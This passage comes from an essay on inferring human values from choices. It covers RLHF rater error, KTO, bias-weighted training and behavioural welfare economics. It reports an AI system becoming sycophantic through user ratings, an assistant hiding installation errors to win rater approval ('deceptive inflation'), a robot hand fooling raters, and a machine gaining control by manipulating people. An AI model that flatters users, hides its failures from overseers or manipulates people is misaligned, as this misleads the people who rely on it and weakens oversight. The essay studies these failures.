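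The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests had not detected the problem. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good.

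This is plausibly the padding example on a large scale, with users rewarding agreement and the model learning to agree. That reading fits OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its explanation is a diagnosis made afterwards rather than the result of an experiment that isolated the ratings. A thumbs-up also differs from a comparison because the user sees only one response. And if the primary signal was limiting sycophancy, some feedback must have been less biased than the rest, or biased in another direction.

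The episode also shows that the ratings were only one of several influences on the model. The description of OpenAI's process that Willison (2025) quotes starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, and the company said it was always experimenting with new reward signals. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much developers now depend on human comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes RLHF as widespread in 2026, and researchers continue to publish new ways of learning from preferences, such as *SLIME* (2026). These papers are evidence of continued interest, but they do not establish what share of training rests on human judgement.

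### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can also be wrong about what the system did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, but raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters whose choices follow the Boltzmann formula but depend on what they believe happened. Under this model, standard RLHF trains the system to do what looks good to the rater. In one example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried to install the software.

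Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts fail. An assistant that reports errors openly is worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 5 = 0.5$ on average, and one that hides them is worth 0. But a rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt values that log at −3. Hiding errors then appears to be worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so training favours it. The incentive disappears only if the rater thinks the probability that an empty log means a hidden failure is more than 5/6.

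Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system gains approval by making the rater overestimate its work. A rater who is too suspicious can cause a different failure, which they call overjustification. If an installation normally prints nothing when it succeeds, and the rater suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is best by standard RLHF but not by the rater's true values must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would not choose.

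Modelling the rater's beliefs can help, but even a perfect model may leave the values undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If the rater considers both equally likely, the value of 6 is an average of the two cases. Each could be worth 6, but success with errors suppressed could also be worth 12 and success without suppression 0, in which case hiding errors really would be the better policy.

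Lang and colleagues tested this in four small settings with simulated raters. Standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any setting. A version that knew the raters' beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because the values were still ambiguous. They also prove that when the values are not ambiguous, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred values. This result is more reassuring than the general results on misspecified models, but it covers only errors in the beliefs and assumes the Boltzmann formula is correct.

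Nobody could write down a real rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A rater's score for a video is then

$$G(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega),$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the rater believes feature $\omega$ to be present in observation $o$, and $R(\omega)$ is how much they value it. If a rater gives 3 to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball, and 1 to another in which they believe it also broke a cup, then breaking the cup is worth −2 to them, whatever the hand really did. But if no video ever leads them to believe that a cup broke, their scores contain no information about cups.

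The designer would still need to know the features and the rater's beliefs, but Lang and Forré prove that an exact model of them is unnecessary. A substitute is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and is rich enough to leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the rater's concepts in some form. The work is theoretical and leaves open whether a designer could tell that such a substitute covers a person's beliefs.

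### What raters expect the system to do next

Raters may also consider what the system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who doubts the car's ability may prefer the long one even after watching the car drive safely along the cliff.

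Their model keeps the logistic form but replaces the rewards in a clip with advantages:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{\exp\left(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)\right) + \exp\left(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the two clips, $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $A^{\text{belief}}$ is how much better an action is than the average action of the policy the rater imagines the car will follow. Suppose arriving by the short road is worth 1, falling off the cliff −1, and taking the long road 0. A rater who thinks the car will stay on the short road nine times out of ten values that road at 0.8. If the trained car stays on it only four times out of ten, its real value is −0.2, so the rater has recommended the worse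 road.

In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent on a small grid would act at random, and how often the rater assumed it would. The average returns were:

| Randomness the rater assumed | Agent with 0% random actions | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
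| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was 10 percent randomness, where raters who assumed a perfect agent did better than raters who were right. Underestimating a good agent also did more harm than overestimating a bad one. Expecting half of a perfect agent's actions to be random lowered the result by about 4.5 points, while assuming that a half-random agent was perfect lowered it by about 1.1.

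The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the no-video group.

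So a short video can change preferences. It may have done so by changing participants' beliefs about the car. Their written comments support this interpretation, since those who had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car's skills, but a crash could also make people more cautious about driving in general. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident in. The study did not involve a language model or train any system on the participants' choices.

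A reward model that ignores raters' beliefs about the system could treat a rater's doubts about a car as a preference for slow driving, and a better car trained on the same reward would then be needlessly slow. The rater has made no mistake if the current car really is unreliable. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of the system's behaviour before they choose, but warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate raters by choosing examples that hide failures.

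### Prospect theory in the training objective

Some training methods borrow a systematic bias from psychology but do not use it to correct the raters. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the typical person values a gain of $z$ dollars at $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of the same size at $-2.25\,z^{0.88}$. If such a person gives both sides of a coin toss equal weight, they would refuse a toss that wins them \$200 or loses them \$100, because the gain counts for 106 and the loss for 129.

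Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training objective with a similar shape, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, and no comparisons. The reward $r$ of a response is the logarithm of how much likelier training has made it than it was under the reference model, and $z_0$ is a reference point based on the average change. Training maximises

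$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(b(r - z_0)) & \text{for a desirable response}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(b(z_0 - r)) & \text{for an undesirable one,}\end{cases}$$

where $b$ sets how quickly the value levels off and the two $\lambda$s set the weight of each kind of label.

The default settings leave out loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, because they give desirable and undesirable examples the same weight of 1. After adjusting for unequal numbers of the two labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They chose this range because it performed well on benchmarks, though they suggest giving undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

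KTO's objective contains an assumption about mistaken labels. When a rater calls a response desirable but the model already gives it a very low reward, KTO almost ignores the label. At $b(r - z_0) = -5$, the gradient with respect to the reward is about 3 percent of its value at zero. With the usual Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, the gradient is largest for the choices to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Ignoring such labels is sensible if they are mistakes, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also discard correct labels that are hard to learn from.

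In the paper that introduced it, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), which is widely used and applies the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model, in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5 percent after training with KTO and 40.0 percent after training with DPO. Later work has adapted KTO, including *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual. But a higher mathematics score does not show that KTO's objective describes raters accurately. Evans and colleagues inferred Alice's impatience so that they could separate it from what she wanted, whereas KTO maximises the value that its imagined person perceives, so any bias in that perception becomes part of the training target.

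### Trusting some choices less than others

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives every comparison its own $\beta$. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

$$\beta = \sigma\bigl(k(\theta - D)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ is how sharply it falls.

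One of the paper's examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge uses the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who answers correctly keeps a high $\beta$.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke such biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with $\beta$ fixed at 1 answered under 2 percent of the questions in the larger dataset correctly, although a quarter of the raters' choices had favoured the correct answer. This is the same amplification as in the padding example. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better. With a variable $\beta$, the model was right 67.6 percent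 of the time, up from 42.4 percent before this training. On a smaller dataset, the variable $\beta$ also beat the fixed values, but its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant, with only 21 test questions.

The method gives suspect choices less weight but never counts them as evidence for the other answer. When biased choices outnumber correct ones by three to one, the reward model favours the correct answer only if the correct choices get more than three times the $\beta$ of the biased ones. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a judge that assigns a probability of bias of 0.9 to the biased choices and 0.1 to the correct ones produces a ratio of more than 50, which is enough. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 2.7 and the reward model still favours the biased answer. If every rater fell for the bias, no setting would recover the right answer.

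The gains therefore depend heavily on how accurately the judge detects bias. For the 21 types of bias in the larger dataset that it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training on a fixed $\beta$. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge tended to get wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those types. They chose $k$ and $\theta$ by how well the result separated correct answers from biased ones. All of these steps require somebody to know which answers are biased.

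The paper acknowledges that letting a language model decide what people truly prefer, when they have said something else, risks paternalism. The researchers respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works for the Linda problem, because probability theory settles which answer is wrong. But a user who prefers a reassuring reply to a blunt one may be falling for flattery or may want reassurance, and the model can't tell which from probability theory or the record of the user's choices.

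## Is an error model easier to get right than a utility function?

The designers who used a language model to discount biased ratings had to know beforehand which answers were biased. This may be true of hand-written error models in general: listing people's mistakes may take much the same knowledge as listing their values. Paul Christiano has argued along these lines, and so has Rohin Shah in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. Together their points make an argument with four premises:

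1. People's values are too complicated for anyone to write down correctly, and a machine that optimises an incorrect list can do great harm.
2. A machine that learns values from behaviour, and is meant to do better than the people it watches, needs an error model that the behaviour cannot supply.
3. People's mistakes are also too complicated for anyone to write down correctly.
4. An incorrect error model leads to an incorrect utility function, which does the same harm as one written by hand.

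If all four are true, writing the error model by hand only relocates the specification problem from values to mistakes.

The case against writing values directly is strong but not conclusive, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that the designer has to assume something about people's mistakes. But a short assumption might be enough. A commenter on Christiano's argument proposed giving people more and more information about the results of their actions and more time to deliberate, then having the machine extrapolate to what someone with unlimited information and time would choose. Christiano would rather define value through a process of deliberation than infer a utility function from behaviour.

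Shah points out that schemes like this usually amount to an assumption about mistakes. Here the assumption is that people make fewer mistakes when they know more and think longer. It takes one sentence to state and is mostly plausible, but it fails for people who become obsessed by thinking about something for too long, or who get their information from a source with a stake in the answer.

### Are mistakes as complicated as values?

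Christiano doubts that an error model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, because he thinks human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be reproductive success, which is not what the designer wants to know.

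A model of behaviour can be learned from people's choices, as Centaur was, instead of written by hand, which makes the comparison less discouraging. But predictive accuracy can't identify the right error model, so checking the model is as much a problem as its length.

For choices between two options, a full list of a person's mistakes contains as much information as a full list of her best options, provided the designer knows what she chose. Suppose the woman at breakfast chooses cake on a tired morning. Marking that choice as a mistake means that fruit was better for her, and marking it as correct means that cake was better. Ignoring ties, the designer can work out either list from the other, so writing down her mistakes case by case saves the designer no work.

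A hand-written error model saves the designer work only if the rules describing a person's mistakes are shorter than a description of the values they help infer. For example, the rule "disregard what she chooses when tired" covers every choice she makes when tired, and may apply to other people too. The relocation argument is right about models that list mistakes one by one, but it doesn't settle whether good rules exist.

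Shah is surely right that any hand-written model of human error will be misspecified, but this is true of every model, so the question is how much harm the misspecification does.

Whatever part of a bias the model misses ends up in the inferred values, but this may do less harm than leaving a value out altogether. Suppose a machine divides a person's time between earning money ($m$) and seeing friends ($f$), and both have diminishing returns:

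$$U = w_m \ln m + w_f \ln f, \qquad m + f = 1.$$

The best division of time gives each activity its share of the total weight. If the true weights are 1 for money and 2 for friends, a third of the time should go to money. If a designer writes the utility function and forgets about friends, the machine devotes all the time to money, and $U$ falls without limit. Suppose instead that an observer infers the weights from behaviour but overlooks a bias that makes money seem 60 percent more important than it is. The inferred weights are then 1.6 and 2, so the machine devotes 44 percent of the time to money, and the person loses less than 0.1 units of utility.

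So the two kinds of misspecification don't always do the same harm. An observer can learn from behaviour that people care about their friends, even if the observer misjudges how much. But this works only if the inferred utility function can include friends, and most methods require the designer to list the things people might value. The bias must also be too small to reverse a preference. An observer who misses the bias of the smoker who wants to quit would do better to leave cigarettes out of the utility function.

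### What one error model could save

Probably the best reason to expect an error model to take less work to specify is that one model could apply to everyone, whereas a designer would have to write a separate utility function for every person with different tastes. If a million people overweight immediate rewards according to the same formula, the designer could use that formula and their behaviour to infer a million different utility functions.

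The same kind of bias may vary in strength from person to person, and within one person from domain to domain. But a program can estimate the strength for each person, and in Chan and colleagues' simulations, modeling the right kind of bias often helped even when the strength was wrong. An error model therefore leaves the designer much less to specify if it has the right kind of bias, but there is little evidence that anyone can get this right for real people.

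Researchers can also measure some biases when they know the right answer. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe how to do this with bets. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row. A person can bet on tails, which wins \$1 with probability 0.45 if tails comes up, or on heads, which wins \$1 with probability 0.55 if heads comes up. The overall chance of winning is 22.5 percent with tails and 27.5 percent with heads. Someone who picks tails either thinks tails has at least a 55 percent chance or cares about something besides the dollar. If the same person favours heads after six tails, and neither side before any flips, the obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that the side that hasn't come up is "due".

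Knowing that a person commits the gambler's fallacy lets an observer learn more about what they want. Suppose a coin has landed heads six times in a row, and the person prefers a bet that gives them blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads to the reverse bet. Both bets give an even chance of each fruit, so an observer who assumes the person's beliefs are correct learns nothing about their taste. An observer who knows about the fallacy sees that the person wants blueberries on tails, the side they think is more likely, and concludes that they prefer blueberries.

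The method has three steps. The designer first makes a minimal assumption about preferences, such as that people like money, so that bets reveal beliefs. The designer then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities, and finally looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour in other settings. Kőszegi and Rabin recognise that the first step can fail. An investor who owns shares may bet that prices will fall because they would need the money more if that happened, just as an ice cream seller may bet on rain. People may also bet on their own behaviour to influence it. Someone who watches television three days out of four might bet that they will exercise, to give themselves a reason to do it.

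A bigger limit is that the method needs a fact to compare the person's judgment with. The designer can compare a belief about a coin with the coin's true probability, but has no similar standard for how much a person should care about tomorrow.

Some rules for inferring values from choices don't require measuring people's biases. A second commenter on Christiano's argument suggested that choices reveal values more reliably when they are easy. A person who declines to shoot their own foot off presumably values having feet. But suppose the person loses a foot for wrongly guessing whether some distant digit of pi is even. A machine that assumes perfect choice will infer that they wanted to lose it, while one that allows for limited computing power will infer only that the calculation was too hard. Christiano replied that most of the difficulty was in writing the prior over goals and ways of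 thinking, which nobody knew how to do. The rule is sensible but limited, because many lapses are easy choices. Alice, for example, could easily tell that she was walking into a donut store.

### Only the mistakes that could be catastrophic

The commenter who proposed extrapolating from deliberation also suggested that a designer might need to model only the mistakes that could lead to disaster, because a fairly simple description of a few human limitations might remove most of the risk from powerful AI. The machine still couldn't predict whether people would want a new city to be more like New York or Jakarta, but the description would be enough to keep it from taking control away from them.

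Limiting the error model to catastrophes is a promising way to shrink the task, since people agree far more about what would be a catastrophe than about city planning. The model would mainly have to cover cases in which people approve of something because they don't understand where it leads.

However, a machine can take control by manipulating people, and manipulation is hard to describe without a theory of people's values. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner points out that if a machine's model of people leaves no room for manipulation, the machine will take their approval of a deception as evidence that they love being deceived. Calling an influence manipulative means rejecting some of the preferences that people show under it, and somebody has to decide which. There is also little behaviour to test such a model on, because hardly anyone has yet had to decide whether to hand over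 control of a company or a country to a machine.

### Asking people how to model them

In his own, more ambitious research agenda, Steiner wants to understand what people want from a very capable AI well enough for somebody to write down a principled way of modelling humans. The method would cover higher-order preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences and about how others should interpret them.

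His sketch starts with a machine that has unlimited computing power and considers a huge number of predictive models of the world, each including some claim about what a person values. For example, one model might treat eating, taking the bus and dancing as basic events, and predict a person's evening from the claim that they like dancing. The designer writes initial rules for scoring the models, perhaps by accuracy and simplicity, and labels a few situations as good. The machine combines the models into an estimate of what the person values, including how they want others to model them. It then adjusts the scoring rules slightly to respect those wishes, and repeats the process.

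Suppose the most accurate models describe a smoker as wanting cigarettes, but the smoker wants others to treat this desire as an addiction rather than a true preference. The adjusted rules will then give the desire less weight. This appeals to a designer because the smoker has classified the smoking as a mistake, so the designer doesn't have to.

Steiner admits that the sketch needs several miracles, and says that at present nobody could design a satisfactory value learner even with unlimited computing power. The machine has to infer the higher-order preferences too, and at first it does so by the designer's starting rules. Different starting rules might therefore lead to different conclusions, and nothing in the sketch rules this out. People's statements about themselves are also open to doubt. Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument noted that someone who professes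 a desire but never acts on it may be pretending. The smoker may want to quit, or may only have learned to say so.

If it worked, the agenda would still improve on a fixed list of biases, because it gives the person some say in what counts as an error. A hand-written model leaves this to the designer, whose choice is partly a value judgement.

### One choice, two utility functions

Impatience is the easiest case to put into numbers. Suppose exercise takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of health later, and a person gives half weight to anything after the current day. A week ahead, both the effort and the health are in the future, so exercise looks worth $0.5 \times (8-6) = 1$ and the person plans to do it. On the day, only the health is halved, so exercise looks worth $0.5 \times 8 - 6 = -2$ and they watch television instead.

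If the half weight is a bias, exercise is worth 2 units to this person, and a machine should help them keep to the plan. If the half weight reflects how much they care about the present, exercise is worth −2 on the day, and the machine should let them skip it. Both explanations fit a person who plans to exercise and then doesn't.

Most people would probably side with the plan here, but the right choice is much less clear in a case with the same structure that Kőszegi and Rabin describe. A pregnant woman intends to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but when the time comes, she has one. Perhaps she lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case the best policy is to hold her to the earlier choice. Or perhaps she suffered from projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much our preferences will change when our condition does. In that case,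 she could not appreciate the pain beforehand, and the later choice was right. She clearly mispredicted her own behaviour, but the two error models give opposite advice about what to do for her.

Other behaviour can help decide between such theories. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) cites an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts priced a dose of a heroin substitute that they would receive at a set future time. Those who were craving when they chose offered significantly more than those who weren't, though the future situation was the same for both groups. Projection bias explains this difference, which weak self-control can't account for. But to say which price was right, the researcher must also assume that people judge a craving best while they have it. That is reasonable for hunger, but for a craving the person wants to be rid of, making that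 assumption comes close to settling the dispute in advance.

Loss aversion raises the same problem. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12. Students who first received the mug, and could then sell it back, valued it at \$7.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with money, on the same terms.

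Suppose the same person would value a mug at \$3.12 without owning it and at \$7.12 as its owner, and a machine can sell this person's mug for \$5. If the pain of giving things up is a bias, the mug is worth \$3.12 and the machine should sell. If people fail to appreciate things until they own them, it is worth \$7.12 and the machine should keep it. Or the loss may really hurt, in which case both values are right and the utility function has to depend on what the person already has. As Infante and colleagues say, the gap looks irrational, but that doesn't tell us whether the higher value is too high or the lower one too low.

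Economists have already proposed a correction of this kind, in effect a hand-written error model, for medical decisions. In Infante and colleagues' account, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers as a guide. They would fit prospect theory to the answers, then reset the parameters for loss aversion and distorted probabilities to the values that expected utility theory implies.

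The correction can change the treatment. Suppose an operation has an even chance of adding two healthy years or taking one away, and the patient's answers show that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The uncorrected value is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2.25 = -0.125$, so the doctor would not operate. With the loss parameter reset to 1, the value is 0.5, and the doctor operates. If losing a year really would hurt this patient more than twice as much as gaining one would please them, the correction has removed something they care about.

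Defaults are the options people get if they do nothing. Suppose 80 percent of employees stay in a pension scheme that enrols them automatically, but only 40 percent join when they have to sign up. The log-odds of being in the scheme are 1.39 and −0.41. With $\beta$ at 1, their average is 0.49, and the default shifts them by 0.90 in either direction. If the shift comes from inattention, being in the scheme is better by 0.49 for the typical employee, and a machine should enrol everyone. If people value keeping the arrangement they have, staying put adds 0.90 to its value, so moving a non-member into the scheme leaves them worse off by 0.41.

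Comparing people's choices under the two defaults, like swapping the products on the shop shelf, shows how strongly the presentation influences what they choose, but it can't establish that this influence is irrelevant to what they value.

Some of these readings are more believable than others. Hardly anybody would defend 0.90 units of attachment to an unsigned form, though the bother of changing pension arrangements is real. The designer can use common sense to reject the implausible readings, but that means making normative assumptions that choice data could not overturn.

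### Economists on the same problem

Behavioural welfare economics studies how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) reports that researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions, so explicit error models are now common in the field. But economists have not agreed on how to justify an error model, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* calls the existing approaches a "hodgepodge".

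Kőszegi and Rabin show that even if people make no mistakes, their choices reveal nothing about their welfare without further assumptions, because people may care about which options they have as well as which one they get. In their extreme example, a person always picks cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were unavoidable. No choice could show this to be false, because death is avoidable whenever the person has a choice.

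A milder version matters more in practice. Someone could throw out the candy in their house, but keeps it and eats it. They may like candy, or they may wrongly expect to resist it, or they may know they would be better off without it but find throwing it out a humiliating admission of weakness. In simple settings, the person makes the same choices in all three cases, but a machine that removed the candy would harm them in the first and might help them in the other two. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that a fully rational model can reproduce the choices predicted by any theory of mistakes, and can be built to imply the same welfare judgment or the opposite one.

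They accept that every approach needs assumptions that choices can't confirm, and they propose picking reasonable ones. When someone bets on changes in coin flips, they prefer to explain it by the gambler's fallacy rather than a taste for such bets, because the fallacy is psychologically plausible and predicts behavior in other situations. A designer who follows them would state the error model's normative assumptions openly and test everything else. This seems the right way to write an error model, but it works best where the assumptions are as uncontroversial as "people prefer more money", and much of what people care about requires more contentious ones.

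Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without a theory of people's true objectives. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the advantage is avoiding potentially unverifiable assumptions about objectives and how they relate to choices. The designer lists the conditions that may affect a choice but shouldn't count, such as the default, the time of choosing or a random number the person has just heard. Then $x$ is better than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever those conditions are. Otherwise the two are unranked.

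For the person with the mug, this criterion ranks the mug higher than any sum under \$3.12 and lower than any sum over \$7.12. It does not rank the mug against sums in between. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking never cycles, however inconsistent the person's choices are, so a machine that followed it could not trade its way back to where it started. As the inconsistencies shrink, the criterion approaches ordinary welfare analysis.

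With impatience, it can leave almost everything unranked. Suppose a person gives everything after the present day a weight of $b$, on top of an ordinary discount factor $\delta$. If every choice counts as evidence, Bernheim and Rangel prove that one plan $x$ is better than another plan $y$ only if

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} (b\delta)^k u(x_k) \;>\; u(y_0) + b\sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u(y_k),$$

where $u(x_k)$ is the utility that plan $x$ brings $k$ days from now. Take $b$ as 0.95, which is a very mild bias, and $\delta$ as practically 1. Is it better to get 100 units in thirty days or 30 units today? The left side for the later reward is $0.95^{30} \times 100$, or about 21, which is less than 30. For the earlier reward it is 30, which is less than 95. So the criterion can't rank them, although most people would find the answer obvious.

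By this standard, any mistake that a person makes consistently also counts as the better choice for them. If Bob would keep smoking under every condition on the designer's list, smoking counts as better for him. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude some choices from the evidence, and in related work they suggest excluding those made when the person couldn't properly attend to or process the information.

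Excluding choices still requires an error model, but a much cruder one that is easier to write. The designer has to say which choices to ignore, but not how much each bias affects them. When such a model has too little information, it often produces no ranking, which a machine can treat as a reason to leave the decision to the person. The designer must still decide which choices to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel themselves treat hunger as really changing what food is worth, but in one experiment, office workers who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to order an unhealthy snack for the following week. Hunger affects the value of a snack when the person eats it, but presumably not when they order it a week earlier.

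### If there is no rational self to uncover

An error model assumes that correcting a person's errors would reveal their real preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that economists haven't justified this assumption. They argue that economists usually model a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, and treat the agent's preferences as the person's real ones. Psychologists have described the shell in detail, but no one has explained how the agent inside would reason its way to complete and consistent preferences.

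Infante and colleagues describe a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. They can think of no principle of sound reasoning that he would then break by taking it, so his choices might depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

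If they are right, an error model can fail even when it describes every psychological process correctly, because for some pairs of options there is no hidden preference. A designer who corrects Joe's choices until they are consistent would be making up a preference on his behalf. Christiano suspects something similar. He says advances in cognitive science seem more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it.

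The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy identical energy on a needlessly expensive tariff are making a mistake, since the prices give an objective ranking. And an error model may not need a literal inner agent if people accept the standard that their choices violate. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own first answers to a pair of gambles violated the axioms of his theory of rational choice. He restated the gambles as lottery tickets and, after reconsidering, concluded that the axioms were right, although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

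Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this kind of reflection experimentally in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They paid participants to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes defined this way correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

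This is a better basis for calling something a mistake than the designer's opinion, and it could in principle supply part of an error model. But some participants may have revised because an experimenter had just pointed out an inconsistency. Consistency is also a weak requirement. Joe could meet it by always taking cake or by always taking fruit, and an axiom gives him no reason to prefer either.

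### The two tasks side by side

An error model can be much shorter than a utility function, since one set of rules may apply to many people and many decisions. Researchers can also test the parts that concern beliefs about facts in the laboratory. But an error model's failures are harder to notice. Anyone watching the boat circle in the lagoon could see that the score was wrong. When an error model is wrong, the inferred values still fit what people do, so a person's own choices can be cited as evidence for what a machine does based on those values.

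| | Utility function | Error model |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must write | Everything that matters to a person and how much, for each person | How choices depart from values, which influences on a choice don't count, and usually a list of things people might value |
| What the designer can test | Whether people approve of the results, as far as their approval is reliable | Predictions of behaviour, and beliefs where the facts are known, but not whether a departure from the model's ideal is a mistake |
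| How failure shows | A value that the designer forgot gets no weight, often with visibly strange results | A real value gets the wrong weight or the wrong sign, and the result looks like the person's own preference |

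## Can a system be safe although its error model is wrong?

A designer who expects the error model to be wrong can limit the damage by giving the system narrow tasks, making it optimise less, or making it defer to people. The designer can also stop trying to separate values from mistakes and define values by what people would conclude if they knew more and thought for longer.

### Tasks that people already do well

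Christiano thinks that simple error models have been good enough so far because designers have used them on narrow tasks. When people drive across town, for example, they sometimes miss turnings or brake late, but most of what they do serves their aim, so there are few mistakes for the error model to account for. According to Skalse and Abate's results, the Boltzmann model can tolerate occasional mistakes like these.

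A narrow task also limits which values matter. A driver's choice of route doesn't change the price of housing, so a reward function for driving can leave housing out. But a city planner affects housing, commuting and friendships for decades. Few planners can try several designs and compare the results, so the most common choice may be a mistake that most of them share.

But a task can stop being narrow when a machine takes it over. A program that chooses routes for one driver does little harm by ignoring noise and fumes. If the same program directs every car in the city, it may send all the traffic past a school to save each driver a minute. Its error model may still describe drivers well, but no driver could have filled that street alone, so their route choices never showed how much they would mind the traffic there.

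### Choosing among ordinary actions

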